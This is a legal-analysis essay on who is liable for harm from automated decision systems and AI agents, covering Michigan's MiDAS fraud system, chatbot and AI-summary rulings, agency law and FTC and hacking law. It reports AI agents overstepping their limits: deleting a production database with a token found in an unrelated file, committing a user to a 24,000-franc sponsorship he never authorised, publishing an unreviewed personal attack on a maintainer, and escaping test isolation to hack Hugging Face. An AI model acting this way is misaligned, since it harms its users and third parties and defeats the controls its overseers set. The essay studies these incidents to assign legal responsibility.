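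Goodwin is more optimistic about Colorado and expects firms to keep testing their systems, because they will need to explain decisions and defend themselves against discrimination claims. That is plausible for a large bank with lawyers overseeing compliance, but less so for a small landlord who thinks the attorney general will never investigate.

Ziegler wants regulators to collect and publish more data on refusals and to require letters that explain the individual decision. Regulators could also regularly audit random samples of refusals, as scholars have proposed for government agencies.

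## Who compensates people wronged by a government's system?

A court can order a state agency to stop using an unfair system without awarding anything to the people the system has already harmed. In the United States, states are largely immune from damages claims in federal court, their officials have a separate immunity, and contractors tend to blame the agency. People in Michigan faced all of these obstacles after the state's unemployment agency let software accuse them of fraud. Some of them obtained a settlement seven years after they first sued, but only once Michigan's highest court had allowed claims against the agency itself.

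### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It followed fixed rules and searched up to six years of records. An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when a claimant's earnings did not seem to match her benefits. To compare them, MiDAS averaged her income over a 13-week quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. Wages from a job she started in March could therefore make her January benefits look improper, as Judge Alice Batchelder pointed out in her partial dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

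MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. Her answer to the first question made no difference. The second offered eight answers. MiDAS automatically found fraud if she chose "I needed the money", said that someone else had filed the claim for her, or missed the deadline, which was usually ten days. Only "Other" took the case out of the automated process, and no option let her say that she had met the rules.

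Many people had little chance of replying because the agency sent the questionnaires to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked, often months or years after they had stopped claiming. US Department of Labor investigators found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from a failure to respond.

After finding fraud, MiDAS sent the person three letters demanding repayment and a penalty of up to four times the benefits. The letters gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency left more than 90% of the calls unanswered. Patti Jo Cahoo's letters demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty, a total of $35,475 plus interest. One Michigan official said most states charged a fraud penalty of 10% to 15%, which would have been at most $1,064 for her. If anyone did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take their tax refunds and part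 of their wages.

### How many findings were wrong?

MiDAS was involved in 67,740 findings of fraud, according to state evidence that Judge Batchelder cites. The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015, later reviewed 22,427 of them, and concluded that about 93% were wrong. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) repeats that figure, along with an estimate that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

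The 93% figure probably overstates the error rate for the whole system. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2018 that a larger review had found errors in 85% of the fully automated findings and 44% of those involving staff, or about 44,000 of roughly 63,000 findings. Some of the people affected may still have owed money. Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. If so, she owed the benefits back but not the penalty. Her case was harder to judge because she had also signed a court settlement admitting fraud.

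Staff involvement seems to have helped, but staff often applied the same rules as the software, and it was not always clear who had decided. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* notes that her file had the word "batch" next to the final steps, which meant MiDAS had taken them. These steps happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

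### An order to stop, but no money

Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute, allows claims only against a "person". In *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a state is not one. The Eleventh Amendment also prevents people from suing a state for damages in federal court unless the state consents or Congress has validly removed its immunity. Cities and counties have neither protection, and people can sue them for harm caused by an official policy or custom. Someone wronged by a city's software is therefore better placed to seek compensation than someone wronged by a state's.

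People can get around a state's immunity by suing the responsible official for an order governing future conduct, which the Supreme Court has allowed since *Ex parte Young* (1908). But such an order can't require the state to pay for past harm. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois officials had taken too long to process applications for disability and old-age assistance. The Supreme Court held that a federal judge could order them to meet the deadlines from then on, but not order the state to pay the benefits it had wrongly withheld.

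The first federal case about MiDAS, *Zynda v. Arwood*, had the same limit. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the state eventually agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its fraud findings. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. These changes were valuable to thousands of people, but *Zynda* dealt only with the future, as the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* explained in 2018. By the time the agency reconsidered Cahoo's case in February 2017, she had gone through bankruptcy and, she alleged, lost her home. The agency had gone to court a month earlier to stop the bankruptcy from cancelling her debt.

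### Suing the officials

In March 2017, Cahoo, Mendyk and three others sued three companies and 19 individuals for damages. Suing officials personally avoids the state's immunity, but officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. A right is normally clearly established if earlier cases had made it clear to any reasonable official that the conduct was unlawful. This requirement is meant to give officials fair warning before they have to pay.

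The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, first considered the case in 2019, before the two sides had gathered evidence, so it assumed that the alleged facts were true. The complaint alleged that MiDAS ended people's benefits immediately, without a prior hearing. The court held that the right to a prior hearing was clearly established, because *Goldberg v. Kelly* had required one for welfare payments since 1970, and that using a new technology did not change this. The plaintiffs lost on two other constitutional claims. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), they had not alleged that officials intentionally singled them out, as their equal protection claim required, and their Fourth Amendment rights were not clearly established in this context.

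In 2023, the court ruled two to one for the last two officials in the case. The trial judge, David Lawson, had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because a court would have to ask whether each person had received notice. The claims had also changed, because the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had been receiving benefits when MiDAS accused her. They lost money months or years later, after the agency had sent notices and the time to appeal had passed. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was inadequate. He agreed that it made no sense to use a program to decide whether someone had meant to deceive the agency, but he did not think this answered the legal question.

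Judge Batchelder thought the plaintiffs lost their property as soon as the agency issued the fraud finding, because the finding disqualified them from benefits and imposed a debt. In her view, the only earlier warning was a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. She seems right about how the system worked in practice, since a right to appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the debt. But Sutton needed to show only that the law was unsettled, which is harder to dispute.

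A serious weakness of qualified immunity is that courts can find the law unclear without deciding whether the official's conduct was unconstitutional. The majority did this with the questionnaires and notices, so an official who uses a similar questionnaire next year can make the same defence.

The plaintiffs also had to prove what each official had done, because section 1983 does not make managers liable merely for being in charge. In his 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claims against three managers. One ran the unit that collected the debts but had no say in the fraud findings and no power to stop collecting.

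He had allowed the claims against the other two officials to continue. Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director six months after MiDAS went live, and her name was on the forms. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy group, testified that he had recommended against the automatic fraud rules and that the agency had ignored him. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit considered only their responsibility for the wording of the forms, because nobody had produced evidence connecting them to how the agency delivered the letters. This hurt the plaintiffs, because Sutton thought they had a better argument that the agency had failed to follow up when the post office returned its letters.

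### When a contractor counts as the state

The companies were attractive defendants because they did not share the state's immunity and, as Judge Lawson explained, could not claim qualified immunity either. But a company is liable under section 1983 only if its conduct counts as state action. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), this happens mainly when the company performs a function that has traditionally belonged to government alone, when the government compels it to take a particular action, or when the two act jointly.

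Public funding alone does not make a private organisation a state actor. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, even though nearly all its funding was public. But in *West v. Atkins* (1988), it held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract was acting for the state, because the state had delegated to him its own duty to provide medical care. A company that sells an agency standard software and has no further involvement is probably closer to the school, while one that helps design the process for deciding people's cases is closer to the doctor.

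FAST Enterprises configured almost all of MiDAS and trained the Michigan agency's staff. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, helped write the requirements for the system and managed the project. Judge Lawson held in 2018 that the companies had acted under colour of state law because they had worked with state officials to put the system in place.

The plaintiffs still had to show that the companies caused the harm, and each company blamed the agency. FAST said it had followed the agency's instructions. It also argued that MiDAS was not a "person", which was true but irrelevant, because the plaintiffs were suing FAST. The Sixth Circuit had rejected this sort of argument in 2019, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself". CSG had advised the agency to average people's income in some cases and to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. But it had also proposed a clearer questionnaire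 and a human examiner to review the software's recommendations, and the agency adopted neither.

Judge Lawson sent the question to a jury. He asked whether the harm would have happened without each company's work, and whether the company could have foreseen how the agency would use it. A jury could answer both questions against both companies on the evidence, although he found FAST's defence more persuasive because FAST may have had little control over the agency's policies. That distinction seems fair, because a programmer who codes a client's rule has less influence over it than the consultant who recommended it. But the programmer may still be able to see that the rule will punish innocent people.

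FAST also argued that it had relied in good faith on the law as it then stood. Judge Lawson rejected this defence, partly because Michigan law already required the agency's "representatives" to examine claims, and MiDAS was not a representative. The claims against both companies were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled for the officials in June 2023.

### *Bauserman* and the agency's own liability

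Grant Bauserman sued in a Michigan state court instead. In December 2014, the agency told him that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. That September, it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and it later returned the money. By then, Bauserman had sued the agency for violating the state constitution's guarantee of due process. The Eleventh Amendment does not apply in state courts, and his claim did not depend on section 1983.

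The first dispute was over a six-month deadline for claims against the state. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time ran from when the agency first took someone's property, not from the fraud finding. Bauserman was therefore in time, but another plaintiff, Karl Williams, was not. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by March 2015, and anyone whose money the agency first took before then was likely to be too late as well. A later date of loss helped Bauserman meet the deadline, but in *Cahoo* it helped the officials argue that their notices had come before the loss.

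In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can recover damages from the state for violations of its constitution. Damages are unavailable only if the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The agency being sued argued that people could use its appeals process. The court replied that an administrative appeal can't decide constitutional questions or compensate someone for the further harm that a false accusation causes, such as bankruptcy.

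The court also held that the state is responsible for what its agents do, whether or not they are following official policy. A claimant therefore doesn't have to identify the manager who approved a form.

Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature may create a right to damages. His concern is reasonable because damages come out of public funds and judges do not set the budget. But the majority left the legislature free to design its own remedy, as long as that remedy protects people at least as well. In a separate opinion, Justice Welch expected successful claims to be rare because other remedies are usually adequate.

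Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle the Bauserman case. The settlement came before any trial on whether the agency had broken the law. The Michigan Supreme Court had decided only that Bauserman's allegations, if true, would entitle him to damages.

People in other states may not be able to do the same. The Michigan court acknowledged that state courts were almost evenly split on whether to allow such claims. It relied heavily on an Iowa decision, *Godfrey*, which Iowa's supreme court overruled in 2023. Victims of a federal agency's system have even less chance of bringing a similar claim. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that in *Egbert v. Boule*, decided weeks before *Bauserman*, the US Supreme Court almost entirely ruled out damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution unless Congress has authorised them.

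### Does automation leave nobody liable?

*Cahoo* gives some support to Mukherjee and Chang's fear of an "accountability chasm". If a caseworker wrongly accuses someone of fraud, the victim knows whose decision to challenge. With MiDAS, agency staff drafted the questionnaire, CSG recommended averaging, FAST programmed the rules and another unit collected the money, so each could point to somebody else who had made an important choice.

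But much of the difficulty comes from section 1983, which depends on finding an individual at fault, rather than from automation. Sutton wrote that he would have decided the case the same way if staff had carried out every step. Large agencies divided up their work long before they had computers. Software can make responsibility easier to trace, because somebody has to write down what it should do. Michigan requested bids for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", and that request is better evidence of a deliberate policy than most victims of a careless caseworker could find.

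*Bauserman* is a good answer to the problem where it applies, because the agency chose to use MiDAS and could switch it off. The agency's contingency fund also grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016, according to the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*. If the agency thinks a contractor was to blame, it can pursue the contractor much more easily than a laid-off worker could. But *Bauserman* shows only that courts can hold an agency liable, and three of the seven judges would not have done so.

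A legislature could make the agency's liability more certain by requiring it to pay a fixed sum for every automated accusation that proves wrong. At $1,000 each, about 44,000 wrong findings would have cost Michigan $44 million, more than twice the settlement, and the money would have reached people who never sued. If only 2% of the 63,000 findings had been wrong, the cost would have been about $1.3 million. That difference would have given the agency a strong reason to test MiDAS before using it.

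## Is a company bound by what its AI agent does?

Someone wronged by a private company's AI agent usually has to sue in contract or tort, and can't rely on a constitution as Bauserman did. Courts have generally held companies to the information their software gives customers and to the contracts it makes. The law is less settled when an agent does something nobody asked for, particularly if it harms a third party.

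### Whose statement is it?

A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded him C$650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

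Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", which would have been a weak defence even if a human employee had misled the customer. The tribunal said this amounted to arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the case is now famous for that argument. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes those words to the airline, but a passage from the decision in Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that they were the tribunal's. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it.

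Moffatt won his claim in negligence, which required him to show that Air Canada had been careless. This was easy because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman thinks the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the system, and notes that it apparently did not rely on any disclaimer in its terms. A better-prepared company could therefore win a similar case. The chatbot reportedly did not use AI, but this did not affect Moffatt's claim.

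A regional court in Munich relied less on carelessness when, on 28 May 2026, it ordered Google to stop showing false AI summaries about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

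German law normally requires a search engine to act only once someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because it just points to other people's pages. The Munich court held that Google's AI summaries were the company's own statements, because they answered the question in new words and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a chance to check does not excuse a false statement, and that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

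The court's best argument was that if Google had to correct only obvious errors, the publishers would have had no remedy for the rest. They could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had not made the false claims. The SCHUFA case involved a similar gap in protection.

The ruling is only an interim injunction, which in German law does not require proof of fault, and the court awarded no damages. Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view and cites similar rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

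But a Berlin court took a different approach days after the Munich decision. According to Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites, and it declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication. The Berlin case was about trade marks and unfair competition, which may explain part of the difference. Munich's view seems right when a summary contains a claim that appears in none of its sources, but Berlin's is more persuasive when the summary accurately repeats another site's mistake.

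The stakes for Google are high. Schneier estimates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary. But even a hundredth of that figure would be nearly 14 million wrong summaries a day, and a few of those will contain false criminal accusations.

### Contracts that software makes

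American legislatures dealt with automated contracts long before language models. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without a person reviewing each step) can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

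The statutes defeat the argument that a contract needs a human mind on both sides, but they leave open the difficult question of when an unexpected act by the software is attributable to the company that uses it.

Older cases suggest that a company is usually bound by what its AI agent does. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The court reasoned that a computer only follows its programmers' directions, which is hardly true of a language model. But the result still makes sense, because the company chose to let the machine deal with customers and could have limited what the machine offered them.

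A company can sometimes get out of a contract if the other side knew it was a mistake. In 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He would have struggled to enforce the deal, since he obviously knew the dealer did not intend it.

It is harder to establish that one side knew about the other's mistake if both use software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange caused a trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader sued. Singapore's highest court considered what the trader's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and ruled against the exchange because he had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake. The court could rely on the programmer's knowledge because the program followed fixed rules. If a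 language model negotiates a price, its programmers may have no view about that type of deal. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable person would have recognised the price as a mistake.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs when one person can bind another. An agent in this sense is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent. For example, if a boss tells an employee to spend up to $10,000 on laptops, the employee has actual authority to do so.

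Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe, so an agent's own claim to have authority is not enough. Suppose the company gives this employee the title of purchasing manager and she orders laptops for $15,000. The seller can probably hold the company to the order, because her title reasonably suggested that she could place it.

*Acting with AI* discusses a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't afford it, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

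Heyneman probably did not owe the full sum. He had not given the agent actual authority to buy a sponsorship, so the organisers would have had to rely on apparent authority. Their best evidence would be that he let the agent negotiate in his name. That might reasonably suggest the agent could arrange meetings, but spending 24,000 francs is a much bigger step, especially if the organisers knew they were dealing with software. Either side could have avoided the dispute by emailing him to confirm.

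Apparent authority works reasonably well for AI because it depends on the deployer's conduct and the outsider's beliefs. Actual authority fits less well because it depends on what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human agent would understand that the instruction does not cover selling counterfeit handbags. The software might sell them anyway, and a court would struggle to decide what it "believed".

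Agency law also assumes that the agent can be held liable. An employee who exceeds her authority may have to compensate her employer, and an outsider can sue her for claiming a power she didn't have. An AI system can't pay either of them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents.

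Loyalty creates a similar problem. A human agent must put her principal's interests first, and the principal can recover any secret commission she takes from a seller. If a shopping assistant steers its user towards shops that pay its supplier, the user has no claim against the software and must find grounds to sue the supplier instead.

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and notes that a company is bound when its human agent signs a contract in its name. But this is true only if the human had actual or apparent authority, or if the company later approved the deal. Taken literally, his comparison would let a company avoid some of its AI agent's contracts. A stricter rule would often be fairer to customers, who can't see what permissions the company gave its software.

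### The PocketOS deletion

A contract binds the parties to it, but an agent's mistakes can harm many others. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that he had given it a routine task in a test environment. After a problem with its login details, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Railway later recovered the data.

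The car-rental businesses could claim against PocketOS, with which they had contracts. If PocketOS had promised to keep their bookings available, it would not matter whether a person or an agent deleted them, or whether PocketOS had been careful. But software contracts often promise less and cap compensation at a few months' fees.

PocketOS could consider claims against Anthropic, Railway and the maker of Cursor. Its contracts with them would probably limit these claims too. Each company could also blame the others, since the agent deleted the data, the token allowed it to, and the backups disappeared with the original data. PocketOS would have to explain why a powerful token was in a file that the agent could read. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and said he had not known it could delete anything. That would be a good answer if Railway had not made the token's powers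 clear.

A car-rental business had no contract with Cursor's maker or Railway, so it might sue them in negligence. It would probably fail if it had lost only income, since American courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses from a careless party they have no contract with. A customer who arrived to find no record of her booking would have even less chance against either company, but she could claim against the rental business.

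If a careless contractor, rather than an AI agent, had deleted the database, the rental businesses would have had much the same claims against PocketOS. The main difference is that PocketOS could also have sued the contractor.

### California rules out one defence

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

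The statute keeps every other defence. A company can still dispute that its system caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. The statute also creates no new right to sue. In a case like PocketOS's, a defendant could not defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to delete the volume, but it could still try to show that it had no reason to expect an agent to find and use that token.

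The arguments "the AI did it by itself" and "nobody could have predicted that the AI would do it" can sound alike because they may describe the same event. A court should allow the second argument, about foreseeability, only if the defendant addresses what it knew about such systems. By late 2026, a company would struggle to convince a judge that it didn't know coding agents sometimes delete things.

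The bill also affects a comparison that *Acting with AI* makes between an agent that drifts from its task and an employee on a "frolic". An employer is not vicariously liable when an employee abandons her work for her own purposes, as when a delivery driver crashes on a personal trip. The comparison helps identify where an agent left its instructions, but it is a poor reason to excuse the deployer. The driver has her own purposes and her victim can sue her, whereas nobody can sue an AI agent. The paper therefore pairs the idea with strict product liability, so the supplier might pay. But a California deployer that relied on the frolic argument would come very close to the defence the state has banned.

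### Theories of attribution

Scholars have proposed several ways to decide who should pay once an excuse is ruled out. Daniel Gervais and John Nay favour attributing an AI system's conduct to a person or company, without granting the system legal personhood. This approach fits *Moffatt* and the Munich ruling, and avoids the "liability shield" that worried the Law Commission.

Even if the law treats the deletion of the PocketOS database as PocketOS's own act, a court in a negligence case still has to decide whether the act was careless. It could judge the deletion itself, which would have been reckless for a human engineer, or PocketOS's earlier decision to let an agent work where it could reach that token. The first approach makes the company liable far more often.

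Kolt draws on agency law and on the economics of delegation, which studies what happens when someone relies on an agent who knows more than they do. Employers manage that problem through pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. If a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day, a supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need about 278 hours to review them. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' conduct visible and to assign liability. His theory is most useful for spotting what can go wrong before a company deploys an agent, and is less help to a judge who has to divide the loss afterwards.

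Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant, so a company might escape liability by replacing a person with software that has no intentions in the human sense. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose using objective standards instead. Courts could presume that the people responsible for an AI agent intended its foreseeable consequences, or ask whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

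*Acting with AI* describes a case that this theory handles well. In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains open-source software reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it publish blog posts without reviewing them. The operator may not have intended to attack anyone, but a court could ask whether a reasonable person would let an agent publish unchecked claims about named people. The theory can't override every rule about what a defendant must have known, though. Under the First Amendment, an American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

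An objective standard doesn't cover harm that reasonable care could not have prevented, and some scholars would impose strict liability for it. Suppose a company's agent completes a million tasks a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, ten of them each cause a stranger $50,000 of damage. That is $500,000, or 50 cents a task. If the agent saves the company only 30 cents a task, it does more harm than good. A company that is liable only for negligence pays nothing and has no reason to stop. Under strict liability, it would have to stop or find a safer method.

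American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They are unlikely to extend it to AI agents doing ordinary office work, because these agents are in common use and the harm they cause is mostly financial. Opponents can also object that strict liability for AI might push companies back towards human workers who make more mistakes. That risk is real but easy to exaggerate, because employers already pay for their employees' careless mistakes.

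Strict liability is most appropriate when an agent harms someone who had no contract with the deployer and no chance to take precautions. A business customer can negotiate over the risk or buy insurance, so there is less reason to override its contract.

### What the FTC can do

A regulator can act even if no victim sues. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after OpenAI failed to isolate them properly. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, later opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers how they control their agents, how they handle consumers' data, and other incidents in which agents left their test environments. CBS News reported in mid-October that the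 FTC had confirmed that it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, which he considered a way to avoid liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

That is a good answer to a company that ordered the harmful act. It helps less in the Hugging Face incident, unless somebody at OpenAI told the agents to attack an outside company. The better reason to hold OpenAI responsible is that it built and ran the test, and only OpenAI could have contained it.

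Ferguson can, without contradicting himself, hold a company liable for AI agents it runs itself while sparing one that sells a general-purpose tool. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, because other people would be the ones misusing it. The FTC cancelled the settlement in 2025, when he was chair.

The FTC would also have to prove a violation of consumer protection law. To show that a practice is unfair, it needs evidence of substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the practice's benefits. If a company misled consumers about its safety measures, the agency could instead allege deception, which does not require proof of intent. Hugging Face and its users could not sue on either ground, because only the FTC can enforce this law.

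### Can an AI agent commit hacking?

Hacking law may not fit, although it looks like a more obvious basis for a claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits, but its main offences require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in the autumn that this requirement makes hacking laws poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents. If OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack only machines inside a test, the staff arguably did not intend to access Hugging Face's computers.

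It can also be difficult to decide who accessed a site. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in, which Amazon had not agreed to. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win under either the federal Act or California's equivalent.

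The appeals court held that the customer had accessed Amazon, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. If they did, or if Perplexity had more control over the assistant, the result might have been different.

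The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), points out that the court's ruling raises a similar concern, because Amazon might now pursue the users. The court said Amazon could still regulate their access through its terms of service. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and made no final decision on the hacking claims. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

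The ruling would give OpenAI little help over Hugging Face. No customer had asked the agents to go there, and OpenAI was running them itself, so a court could readily treat OpenAI as the one that gained access. The dispute would then be about intent. The presumption Ayres and Balkin suggest might satisfy the intent requirement, but it would be harsh in a criminal case because it could turn a badly designed test into a federal offence.

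Negligence is a better basis for a civil claim. A company that tests whether AI agents can break into computers can easily foresee that they might break into the wrong ones, which is why it isolates them. Hugging Face could argue that inadequate isolation was careless, without having to prove that anyone intended the attack. It would have difficulty recovering financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, if the agents had not damaged anything. Congress could let victims recover these costs when a company carelessly fails to contain its agents, while keeping the criminal offence for people who intend the access.

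## When is the supplier of the AI system liable too?

Someone harmed by an AI system usually sues the organisation that deployed it. She may prefer to sue the supplier, for instance because the deployer has no money or because the same software has turned her down at dozens of companies. The supplier will probably reply that it only sold software and that the deployer chose how to use it. In the United States, she could respond that the deployer had handed part of its own job to the supplier, or that the software was a defective product. In the leading case on each theory, a judge has let the claim go ahead, but neither case has produced a verdict.

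### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and he says he was turned down for all of them. One of the jobs was much like the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no recruiter had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

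His surviving federal claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice hurts one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a system gives good scores to 50% of white applicants but 30% of Black applicants. Under federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and 30% is three-fifths of 50%. The employer can then try to show that the job's needs justify the practice. Someone rejected by a single employer can hardly detect such a pattern, but it might be visible across all of a supplier's customers.

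The federal discrimination laws Mobley relies on apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer, but the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the employer's traditional function of rejecting candidates. She had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. She dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination. She also dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not plausibly alleged that it found candidates for employers.

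Judge Lin, worried about a gap in the law, asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the supplier counted as their agent. This is a good argument for treating suppliers as agents, but it is weaker for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for that without knowing what the software does. Mobley could have sued the employers, but he would have had to bring a hundred lawsuits or one very complicated one.

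### Tools and participants

Many software companies would not be liable under this theory. Judge Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and then excludes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product took no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

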